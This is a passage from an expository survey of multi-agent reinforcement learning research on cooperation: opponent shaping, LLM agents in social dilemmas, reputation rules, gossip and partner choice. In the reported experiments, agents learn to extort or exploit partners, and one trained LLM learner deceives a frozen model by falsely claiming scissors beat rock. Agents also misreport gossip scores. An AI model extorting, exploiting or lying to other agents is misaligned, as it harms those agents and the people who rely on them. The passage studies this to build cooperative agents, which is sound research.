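Let q and r both be 0.5. If B never changed, raising r would lower A's payoff at a rate of 0.5, so an independent learner in A's place learns to reciprocate less. But B is learning too. Its payoff rises with q at a rate of 3r − 1, so the more A reciprocates, the faster B learns to cooperate. If B changes q by 0.1 times that rate at each update, a small increase in r raises B's next q by 0.3 times as much. A higher q is worth 3 − r = 2.5 to A, so the effect through B's learning is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. This outweighs the direct cost of 0.5, and A learns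 to reciprocate more. (If B's learning rate were below about 0.067, the direct cost would be larger.)

Foerster and colleagues, whose naive learners defected almost all the time, turned this calculation into a learning rule called LOLA, for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". Let θ_A and θ_B be the parameters of the two policies, V_A and V_B the agents' long-run rewards, and η B's learning rate. A then changes θ_A in the direction

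∂V_A/∂θ_A + η · (∂V_A/∂θ_B) · (∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B)

A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second term, the last factor is how A's policy affects the direction in which B learns, and the factor before it is how much A gains from a change in B's policy. In the example, the first term is −0.5 and the second is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents ended up playing tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, where full cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2. When they had to estimate the derivatives from play, the probability of tit for tat fell to 66%. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, whereas naive learners took coins of either colour.

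Geng and colleagues showed that tit for tat is unstable among ordinary learners because they have no reason to retaliate. Learners using LOLA have a reason, because retaliating makes defecting less attractive to a partner that is still learning.

The choice of learning rule is also a game between the agents' owners. Foerster and colleagues measured these average payoffs:

| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
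|---|---|---|
| **A learns naively** | A −1.99, B −1.99 | A −1.54, B −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | A −1.28, B −1.54 | A −1.04, B −1.04 |

A selfish owner does better with LOLA whichever learning rule the other owner picks, whereas an owner in the prisoner's dilemma loses by giving its agent a prosocial reward. A more elaborate version of LOLA, designed for a partner that used LOLA, gained nothing, scoring −1.17 against a LOLA agent. But these comparisons covered only learning rules of the same general type.

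### What LOLA needs and what it gets wrong

LOLA requires the partner's policy parameters and rewards. When agents had to infer the parameters from behaviour, the share of coins they picked up in the Coin Game that were their own colour fell to about 60%. LOLA's second derivatives are noisy, and its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out large models.

The result also depends on how a programmer represents the policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single LOLA update can produce very different policies from two neural networks that behave identically but have different weights. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection, even in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's alternative, POLA, limits how far each update changes the agent's behaviour rather than its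 parameters. It also assumes that the partner learns in the same way. In POLA's ideal form, agents that behave alike before an update still behave alike after it. Practical approximations reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA.

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its partner without having to adapt in turn. One remedy is for A to assume that B uses LOLA, then that B assumes the same of A, and so on, but this series does not always converge. Willi and colleagues instead trained a pair of neural networks to produce consistent updates, meaning that each agent's update correctly predicts the other's. The agents learned successfully at a wider range of learning rates and got close to the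 highest total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they did not learn tit for tat. Researchers had also blamed the false assumption for LOLA's tendency to drift away from stable outcomes. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can have the same fault, so the assumption cannot be the whole explanation.

### Looking many updates ahead

In the first example, suppose A fixes r at 0.6. B's payoff is then 0.8q, so B learns to raise q until it always cooperates. A now gets 2.4 per round and B gets 0.8, whereas each would get 2 if both always cooperated. A gets three times as much as B at every value of q, and B lowers its own payoff if it cooperates less. This is extortion, and William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a family of such strategies.

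A could demand even more. With r just above 1/3, it would eventually get almost 2.67 and leave B with almost nothing. But then cooperating would gain B very little, so B would learn very slowly. To find the best r, A has to consider many of B's updates, not just the next one.

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat this as a second game played on top of the first. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows:

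1. Both agents start with random policies and play an episode.
2. B updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. An outer policy looks at the two policies just played and chooses A's policy for the next episode.
4. After 100 episodes, the program adjusts the outer policy to increase A's total reward over all of them, and starts again with new random policies.

The outer policy learns by trial and error how its choices affect B, so it doesn't need second derivatives or B's learning rule. In larger games, it can use a record of past play instead of the policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents a simpler version called Shaper, which replaces the inner and outer policies with one network that keeps its memory across episodes.

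M-FOS learned to extort naive learners. It also learned to exploit LOLA agents, so LOLA's advantage over naive learning does not protect it against every learning rule.

Two M-FOS agents face the original difficulty again, because each is now an independent learner in the outer game. Lu and colleagues therefore first paired each agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. The agents learned to reciprocate and earned more than pairs of LOLA agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) points out that the two training procedures in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* have opposite results. Training against naive learners usually produces exploitation, while training against other shapers produces reciprocity.

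### From extortion to cooperation

Two agents that have learned to extort can end up cooperating because a partner that extorts still rewards cooperation to some extent, so each agent gains by cooperating more. Suppose A and B both start by cooperating, and then each cooperates with probability 0.6 if the other has just cooperated, and never otherwise. Their cooperation soon dies out, and with γ = 0.9, each has a total discounted payoff of 4.35. If A starts to answer every cooperative move with cooperation, its own total rises to 5.29 and B's to 8.09. If B then does the same, both get 20.

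In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with agents that could observe others learning. These learning-aware agents came to extort naive learners, even if they had started out always defecting. When two such extorters then trained against each other, they moved to cooperation. But a group made up only of learning-aware agents, with no earlier training against naive learners, stayed in mutual defection. None of them could watch a partner learn in response to its behaviour, so they had no evidence that they could shape a partner's learning. In a mixed group, mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium. Naive learners made extortion profitable, and the other learning-aware agents pushed the extorters towards cooperation.

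This also suggests why LOLA works. A LOLA agent calculates how a naive learner would respond, but it starts the calculation from its partner's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like another shaper, so both pressures are present. Meulemans and colleagues tested this by increasing the number of updates. Agents that looked 20 updates ahead learned to extort a new naive learner but did badly against each other. Their results improved when the researchers added a term for playing against the partner's current policy.

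The learning rule COALA-PG corrects an error in how earlier methods assign credit. A naive learner might update its policy after a batch of 100 parallel episodes. Another agent's action in one episode then has only about a hundredth of the influence on that update, but the updated policy affects all 100 of the next episodes. COALA-PG credits the action with later rewards from the whole batch, adding up these small effects instead of averaging them away. The earlier method M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. With the same neural networks in the same mixed group, agents trained with COALA-PG cooperated with one another, while those trained with M-FOS defected. The COALA-PG agents also did better in a two-player version of Cleanup, where they divided the cleaning more fairly and less often used a beam that freezes the other player.

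### Varied partners instead of naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues still had to provide naive learners that changed their policies while the shapers observed them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) did not use naive learners. Its agents were sequence models, networks that take the whole history of an episode as input and can adapt to it without changing their parameters. Each game of the repeated prisoner's dilemma lasted 100 rounds. An agent played another learning agent in half its episodes and a random fixed strategy that remembered only the previous round in the other half. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

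Such an agent has to find out how its partner responds. In the running example with γ = 0.9, suppose the partner reacts only to A's last move. Cooperating then earns A more than defecting if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.37. If the partner's chances of cooperating after A cooperates and after A defects are both picked at random, this happens about one time in five. A policy that always defects would miss these cases, and one that always cooperates would earn less than defecting in the rest.

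Agents trained on this mixture learned to cooperate with each other. They did so under a standard reinforcement learning method and under a new one that trains a model to predict the game and favours actions with better predicted results. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

- **No random strategies.** Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection.
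- **Known partners.** Agents that were told at the start which strategy or type of partner they faced also ended in mutual defection.

The second result is more informative because those agents met just as many different partners but didn't need to infer anything from a partner's moves. They therefore had no reason to learn to adapt during an episode.

Weis and colleagues tested each step separately. An agent trained only against random strategies found the best response to a new one within the episode. They froze this agent and trained a second against it, and the second agent learned to extort the first. Two extorters trained against each other became more cooperative, first within episodes and then in their trained policies. Adapting during an episode thus has the same role as the naive learner's updates in the earlier experiments. The result makes cooperation seem more attainable with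 ordinary training, but the evidence so far comes from one two-player game.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent, in the long run, than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Standard policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Write X for A's advantage and Y for B's. Advantage Alignment replaces Xₜ, A's advantage at step t, with the weight

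Xₜ + β · γ · (sum over earlier steps k of γ^(t−k) · Xₖ) · Yₜ

The number β sets the weight of the second term. The derivation assumes that B tends to choose actions with a high value to itself, so A can influence B by changing those values.

To see what the formula does, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, with one earlier step. A is considering an act that costs it 1 and gives B 3. For simplicity, take these as the advantages, so X = −1 and Y = 3. If A's advantage in the earlier step was +2, the weight is

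−1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3 = +3.86

and A becomes more likely to help. If the earlier advantage was −2, the weight is −1 − 4.86 = −5.86, and A becomes much less likely to help. Ordinary learning would give the act a weight of −1 in both cases. A therefore learns to help B when their interaction has gone well for A, and to withhold help or even do harm when it has gone badly. This is learned reciprocity, though nobody has programmed the agent to copy its partner's moves.

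Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the policy's parameters, LOLA's update has a term of the same kind. They also proved that the extra term is zero at any equilibrium, so the method keeps a cooperative equilibrium in place but does not help agents leave permanent mutual defection.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and resisted agents that always defected. In a negotiation game, agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other but kept cooperating when a selfish partner took advantage of them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also cooperated with each other, but could not be exploited in this way.

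### Training language models to be greedy, or to reciprocate

Language models start with habits of cooperation absorbed from human text and from earlier training. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether these habits survive reinforcement learning in three two-player games:

- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.** The instructions call the actions "A" and "B" and do not name the game, so that a model cannot simply recall it.
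- **Split No-Comm.** Two agents divide hats, books and balls, each of which is worth 1 or 10 to an agent. Both know all the values. Each states how many it wants, and if they ask for too many, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests.
- **Trust-and-Split.** Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages before making their requests, and learn the truth after each round.

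In Trust-and-Split, ten coins are worth 100 to the agent with the winning hand. If that agent always takes all ten, each agent averages 50 per round over many rounds. If both always ask for ten, they get five each, worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 per round.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level greedy play would give, then gradually fell towards it. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins. Each agent became greedy by learning from its own payoffs, although the training did not reward greed as such.

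They then trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, with Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector. The table gives average payoffs per round in the other two games. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy agents are models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cooperators are models trained on the sum of both rewards.

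| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Greedy agent with itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment with a greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator with a greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with a cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

A greedy agent gains far more from a cooperator than from an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. Less reassuringly, the last row shows that the reciprocating agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. Prompting an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

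A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new learner to get as much as possible from it. When a learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the learner's reward rose as the larger model's fell. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. New learners found no way to exploit frozen agents trained with Advantage Alignment and learned to cooperate with them, which is good evidence that these agents reciprocate.

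The method needed two further changes to work. Agents sometimes trained against older versions of themselves, and the program compared each result with those from other games that had the same random events, such as the same hands. Without the older versions, agents became greedy in Split No-Comm. Without the matched games, they made almost no progress in Trust-and-Split. But when Piche and colleagues kept both changes and removed the alignment term by setting β to 0, every run became greedy in all three games.

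The training is not yet reliable. Two of the eight Qwen runs still ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same settings, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text.

### Shaping for one-sided gain

A shaper acts to increase its own reward, which may or may not benefit its partner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) showed both outcomes using two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its behaviour changed its partner over time.

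| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |

In the Stag Hunt, the shaper gained most when both agents cooperated, and it led its partner to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. Its partner ended up with 0.10 per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1, so the partner had not learned its best reply by the end of training. This is worse for the partner than ordinary extortion, which leaves a learner at least as well off as mutual defection. Giving an ordinary learner the shaper's extra information did not produce the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from how it learned.

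Garcia Segura and colleagues also raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma until it was the shaper's best outcome, and both agents then cooperated. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. Prosocial rewards can therefore make shaping safer for the partner, but the outcome depends on which reward is used. The agents in these experiments could only choose between two words each round, and agents that can argue, promise or lie may influence one another in other ways.

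An agent that stopped learning could avoid being shaped, but a learner that could study the frozen GPT-OSS-120B's responses found it easy to exploit. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent could in principle overcome extortion by recognising that the extorter can also change its policy, and punishing the extorter until it does. In the example with r = 0.6, B would give up 0.8 per round while it waited for better terms.

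### Private rewards and larger groups

Advantage Alignment needs the other agents' advantages during training, though the finished policy does not use them. A company that trains both agents can supply them. Separate owners would have to reveal or estimate them, and, as with prosocial rewards, an owner could exaggerate how much its agent benefits from help. In the worked example with an earlier advantage of +2, if B's owner reported a benefit of 3 when the true benefit was 0.5, the weight would be +3.86 instead of the correct −0.19.

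Most of these experiments also involved only two agents. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula that adds up the advantages of all the other agents. Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in a seven-player commons game, in which five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a selfish agent trained for the game scores 1, their agents scored 1.63 and the next best method scored 0.94. The researchers chose the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

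The formula for groups still combines everything that has happened to A into one number. In the earlier example of five agents sharing a pool, contributing lowers A's payoff by 0.4 and raises the others' combined payoff by 2.4. If A's earlier advantage was +2, contributing gets a weight of +3.49. If it was −2, the weight is −4.29, even if only one of the four others caused the loss. A then learns to withhold from all of them, including the three who contributed. To treat them differently, A would have to remember who did what and be able to choose whom to help.

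## Reputation and the choice of partners

Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift depend on the same two agents meeting again. In a large population they may not, which leaves the victim of a defection no chance to retaliate. Other agents can respond instead, if they learn what happened. In indirect reciprocity, an agent helps one partner and later receives help from another, because its earlier behaviour earned it a good reputation.

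A reputation system needs an assessment rule, which sets an agent's reputation based on what it did, and an action rule, which sets how agents treat a partner based on the partner's reputation. Papers on reputation usually call the assessment rule a "social norm", although a norm also includes how people act on their judgements.

### Four ways to judge an act

In the simplest systems an agent is either good or bad. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, describe four well-known rules, which look at what an agent did and at its partner's reputation:

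| The agent | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates with a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| cooperates with a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| defects against a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| defects against a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

Suppose every agent starts with a good reputation and is a "discriminator", an agent that cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones. To keep the example short, only the agent named first in each encounter chooses whether to cooperate.

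| Encounter | Under image scoring | Under stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| J defects against K by mistake | J becomes bad | J becomes bad |
| L meets J and refuses to help | L becomes bad | L stays good |
| M meets L | M refuses and becomes bad | M helps and stays good |
| N meets M | N refuses and becomes bad | N helps and stays good |

L only followed the action rule, but image scoring does not take J's reputation into account, so L's refusal counts the same as J's original defection. One mistake has now led three other agents to lose their good reputations. Under stern judging, only J loses its good reputation, and it can recover by cooperating with a good partner.

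### When a good reputation is worth its cost

Suppose an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, and otherwise assumes that the partner is good. In the running example, cooperating costs the agent 1 now. Defecting against a good partner gives it a bad reputation, and its next partner notices this with probability q and withholds a benefit of 3. With γ = 0.9, a good reputation is therefore worth 0.9 × q × 3 = 2.7q, and cooperating pays if q is above about 0.37. Agents must be able to see reputations at least 37% of the time. Geng and colleagues derived the general condition for image scoring:

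γq > c/b.

Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.9. The agents began by always defecting and learned to be discriminators, but they were not allowed to cooperate with a bad partner. Under image scoring, cooperating earns a good reputation whoever the partner is, so the gain from cooperating is 2.7q − 1 whether the partner is good or bad. Without this restriction, the agents would drift towards always cooperating, just as they abandon tit for tat, and defectors could then exploit them.

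Stern judging removes this problem, because an agent that cooperates with a bad partner loses both 1 unit of payoff and its good reputation. As long as nearly everyone is good, the calculation for good partners and the 37% threshold stay the same.

### The leading eight

An assessment rule can also depend on the agent's current reputation. It must then cover eight cases (two reputations for the agent, two for its partner and two actions), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. An action rule covers four cases, one for each combination of the agent's and partner's reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible action rules. This gives 4,096 pairs of rules. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight pairs, known as the "leading eight", that produce a high level of cooperation and under which no agent gains by switching to another action rule.

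The eight assessment rules agree on five cases. Cooperating with a good partner always earns a good reputation, and defecting against one always earns a bad reputation, whatever the agent's own reputation was. A good agent that defects against a bad one keeps its good reputation. In each of the other three cases, the rule can assign either a good or a bad reputation, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. These include stern judging and simple standing, but not image scoring or shunning, which both give a good agent a bad reputation for defecting against a bad one.

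Geng and colleagues found that, with q = 1 and very rare exploration, learners keep to any of the eight pairs if γ > c/b (1/3 in the running example). In their simulations, agents that started by always defecting reached each of the eight. The experimenters had fixed the assessment rule in advance, so the agents did not have to invent or agree on one.

### Two problems of coordination

Learning agents may fail to cooperate even under a good reputation rule. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) trained groups of ten Q-learners while a central authority assigned reputations by stern judging. When the benefit of cooperation was 5 times its cost, the agents cooperated barely more than under a rule that labelled everybody bad, although models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours had predicted about 70%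 cooperation. When the benefit was 10 times the cost, the agents reached about 40%.

Defection remains an equilibrium because a good reputation brings no benefit if other agents ignore it. Reputation thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, in which the agents have to coordinate.

To a learner, the labels "good" and "bad" are just 1 and 0. If all agents cooperate with partners labelled 0 and defect against those labelled 1, stern judging gives everyone the label 0, and they all cooperate. This works as well as the usual reading, in which 1 means good, provided that everyone adopts it. If half the population adopts each reading, agents often defect against partners that meant to cooperate.

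Without a central authority to assign reputation labels, agents also need to judge one another in compatible ways. They get no direct reward for judging, so a careless judge suffers little from its own mistakes.

Anastassacos and colleagues first tested two remedies with stern judging still imposed from above, b = 5 and c = 1. One added fixed agents that always followed the discriminator's rule. Once these made up 20% of the population, the rest reliably learned to cooperate, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. The learners became discriminators too, rather than unconditional cooperators, because stern judging penalises cooperating with bad agents.

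A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. A good reputation has value only with partners that act on it. If a fraction x of the population are discriminators and the rest always defect, the condition therefore becomes γqx > c/b. Anastassacos and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and visible reputations, so x must be above 0.2/0.99, or about 20%. In the running example with γ = 0.9, x must be above 37%.

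The other remedy was "introspection". Each agent learned from a weighted average of its real payoff and the payoff it would get by playing against itself. This favours cooperation, because two cooperators earn more than two defectors, but it does not tell agents which label to cooperate with. Nearly 90% of the agents learned to respond to reputations, yet cooperation never exceeded 75%, because some read the labels one way and some the other. Combining introspection with just 5% fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90%. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two payoffs its weight applies to, and names both 0.6 and 0.8 as the best value.)

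When the agents also had to assign reputations, a randomly chosen third agent judged each encounter. Learners without help ended up defecting. When fixed agents made up half the population, the learners reached only 30% cooperation, but adding introspection raised this to 80%. The learners settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases. This is surprising given the rule's faults, but the fixed half of the population could not learn to cooperate with bad partners, which protected the rule from its main weakness.

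### Larger populations and better learners

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) reports more encouraging preliminary results. In a population of 500 Q-learners, with a central authority again assigning reputations, agents learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but ended up defecting under image scoring and shunning. Discriminators and defectors competed at first, and once there were enough discriminators, the rest of the population quickly followed. Fewer discriminators were enough under stern judging than under simple standing.

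Chiva Gil attributes the difference from earlier results to the learning algorithm and to what the agents can observe. Noisier updates helped agents reach the tipping point, as did updates whose size depended on how often an agent had tried an action. The agents also saw their own reputations. If the next situation includes the agent's own reputation, a Q-learner can learn that a good reputation is valuable. If it includes only the next partner's reputation, it looks the same whether the agent has just cooperated or defected, so the estimated value of defecting stays higher by the payoff that cooperating would have given up.

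Smit and Santos solved the credit problem differently. When one of their agents received help, it credited the benefit to its own most recent action. They studied a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5, with b = 10, c = 1 and occasional errors. Both the agents and the assessment rules could treat the two groups differently. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group.

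Stern judging produced high cooperation and high fairness. The results were less reliable when the authority used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Some populations still became fair and cooperative, but often only the majority benefited from cooperation, even though the rule treated the groups alike. A likely reason is that a majority agent meets the minority in only about 10% of its encounters, while a minority agent meets the majority in about 92%, so a breakdown in cooperation between the groups harms the minority far more.

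### Learning to judge and to act together

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) present COOPER, a method that learns the assessment rule and the action rule at the same time, from the game's rewards alone. The agents form a network, and each keeps a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. In each round, an agent goes through three steps:

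1. A "gossip" network combines its scores with those its neighbours share.
2. A policy network uses the combined scores to choose an action towards its current partner.
3. An "interaction" network updates the partner's score, based on their last two encounters.

During training, the policy takes the scores from step 3 as input, and the learning signal passes back through the policy into both scoring networks. The networks therefore learn to produce whatever scores help the agent choose well, without a preset rule that a high score is good.

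Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine defected against anyone whose reputation was below 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until they trusted it. When it had many connections, its good opinion of the others spread through the network, and they began to cooperate with one another too.

They then trained groups made up entirely of COOPER agents, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, a harder dilemma than the running example. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, ten agents cooperated 73% of the time. The COOPER agents did better than agents trained with LOLA or Advantage Alignment, which received the reputation scores as extra inputs but had no networks designed to process them. Cooperation fell without the gossip network and never developed without the interaction network.

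The method's results depend on the number of agents and their starting scores. With the same amount of training, cooperation was 40% among 30 agents and 34% among 60. Song and colleagues suggest that news takes longer to spread through a larger network. Starting all scores at 1 instead of 0 cut cooperation among ten agents from 73% to 38%.

The agents can also learn a strange rule. When every agent was connected to every other, cooperating lowered an agent's score by about 1 and defecting raised it by about 1. Agents cooperated with partners whose scores were above −0.3. Two agents with scores of 0 therefore cooperate, earning 0.2 each, and their scores fall to −1. Both then defect, earning 0, and their scores return to 0. This cycle repeats, so they earn half of what they would by always cooperating.

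Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because a defector gains nothing. An agent that defects in the first round gets 0.5, then −0.3 when its partner retaliates, for a total of 0.2, the same as for following the pattern. But the agent also loses nothing by defecting, and does slightly better if it discounts the second round. The result is closer to a counter that keeps two agents in step than to a reputation that deters defection.

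### A learning agent that sets the rule

A single agent can also choose the assessment rule for everyone. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, simulated a population of 100 in which each member always cooperated, always defected or discriminated, and sometimes copied a more successful member. The learning agent saw a sample of encounters, picked one of 16 assessment rules for the next step, and received a reward equal to the level of cooperation. It did not play the game and could not see which strategies the members used.

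With a sample of one encounter per step, it did about as well as picking rules at random. With larger samples, it could steer the population to cooperation from more starting points, but not from a mixture of mostly unconditional cooperators and defectors. No assessment rule can have much effect on such a population, because few members respond to reputations.

Even with large samples, the learning agent did worse than a good fixed rule. In this game, stern judging was already available and needed no learning. A learning agent might be useful where the designer does not know which rule works, or where the right rule changes over time.

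### Errors, disagreement and lies

Smit and Santos included three kinds of error, each with a probability of 1%: an agent fails to cooperate when it means to, an observer assigns the wrong reputation, and an agent misreads its partner's reputation. If reputations are public, a wrong reputation does limited harm under stern judging, because everyone acts on the same one and the agent soon gets a new one.

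Reputation is more fragile when opinions are private. If agent L believes agent J is bad, it refuses to help J, and an observer that believes J is good then considers L bad. Pires and colleagues model this by calculating how often two agents disagree. If 90% of the others consider an agent good, two observers disagree about it with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Their equations show how this develops in a population of only discriminators. Under stern judging, L gets a bad reputation whenever it and its observer disagree about the partner, whether L cooperated or defected. With 18% disagreement, the share of good opinions falls from 90% to 82%. That increases disagreement, so the share falls to 70% in the next step, then 58%, and eventually settles at 50%, where a reputation carries no information. Under simple standing, only an unjustified refusal counts against L. The share rises from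 90% to 91% and continues slowly towards 100% if there are no further errors. Stern judging does well in the experiments above partly because a central authority ensures everyone sees the same reputations.

Gossip can restore agreement. In the model, gossip is a series of exchanges, in each of which a randomly chosen agent adopts another agent's opinion. After T exchanges per agent, disagreement is multiplied by e^(−T), so one exchange per agent reduces disagreement of 18% to about 6.6%. Without further errors, stern judging recovers if T is above about 0.69. Pires and colleagues assumed complete agreement in their experiments, so they did not test whether a learning agent could cope with private opinions.

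Gossip spreads false opinions as easily as true ones. When Song and colleagues let COOPER agents misreport their scores, cooperation among ten agents fell from 73% to 47%. They suggest that each agent could keep a trust score for every neighbour, based on how well that neighbour's past gossip matched later behaviour, but they have not tested this. Public records of who punished whom raise similar problems.

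### Choosing a partner

Most of these experiments matched agents at random. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let agents choose their partners. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and picked one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were those of the running example with 1 added to each, and agents received no reward for the choice itself.

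With random pairing, Q-learners learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice, they went through four phases:

1. Agents had not yet learned whom to choose, so each game seemed unconnected to the next, and they learned to defect.
2. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. But cooperators were now the most popular partners, so they played more games.
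3. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners that had defected in their last game. Exploitation became less profitable, and mutual cooperation increased.
4. By about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played tit for tat.

Because partners changed, "tit for tat" here means treating a partner the way that partner last treated anyone. Discriminators follow the same rule under image scoring, but unrestricted learners have reason to abandon it when they are paired at random. Partner choice may protect the rule, because agents can avoid a known defector instead of having to refuse to cooperate with it and damage their own records.

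Adding 1 to the payoffs may also have helped. This makes no difference when all agents play the same number of games, but here popular agents played more. An exploited cooperator got 0 from an extra game, whereas with the original payoffs it would have lost 1.

Partner choice can also backfire, as it did with the conditional cooperators described earlier, which sought out known defectors.

Seeing everyone's last action is a strong requirement. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues studied agents that remembered only what others had done to them. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both players, not just the one that had chosen its partner, learned from each game whether the other was worth choosing. Leung and colleagues then had one randomly selected agent observe each game, so that two agents instead of one learned what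 each player did. With this change, over 90% of games in a population of 30 ended in mutual cooperation after about 17,000 episodes.

Unlike the power to choose a partner, the power to leave one can help defectors. Suppose agents in the running example cooperate with any new partner and leave after a defection. If a defector can find another partner at once, it gets 3 in every round, worth 30 in total at γ = 0.9, while a cooperator gets 20. Leaving then helps the defector because it never faces retaliation. If the search takes one round in which the defector earns nothing, defecting is worth only 3/(1 − 0.9²), or about 15.8, so cooperating is better. One idle round makes cooperating better whenever γ is above 1/2. A bad reputation can cause this delay by making new partners harder to find. Agents that share a fishery or a pasture cannot protect themselves in this way, since refusing to deal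 with a defector does not stop it from using the resource.

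## Norms that arise from sanctions

Agents that share a fishery can punish those that defect, but someone has to carry out the punishment, and the group has to agree on which acts deserve it.

### How likely a fine must be

In the running example, an agent that defects saves 1. Suppose the group charges 4 for any defection, and a defector has to pay with probability p. The expected fine is 4p, so the agent does better to cooperate if 4p > 1, which means p > 1/4. In general, the size of the fine multiplied by its probability must exceed c. A fine of 2 needs a probability above 1/2, while a fine of 20 needs only 5%. This fine applies whoever the partner is, so it removes fear as well as greed. (The fine in the first section fell only on those who defected against a cooperator.)

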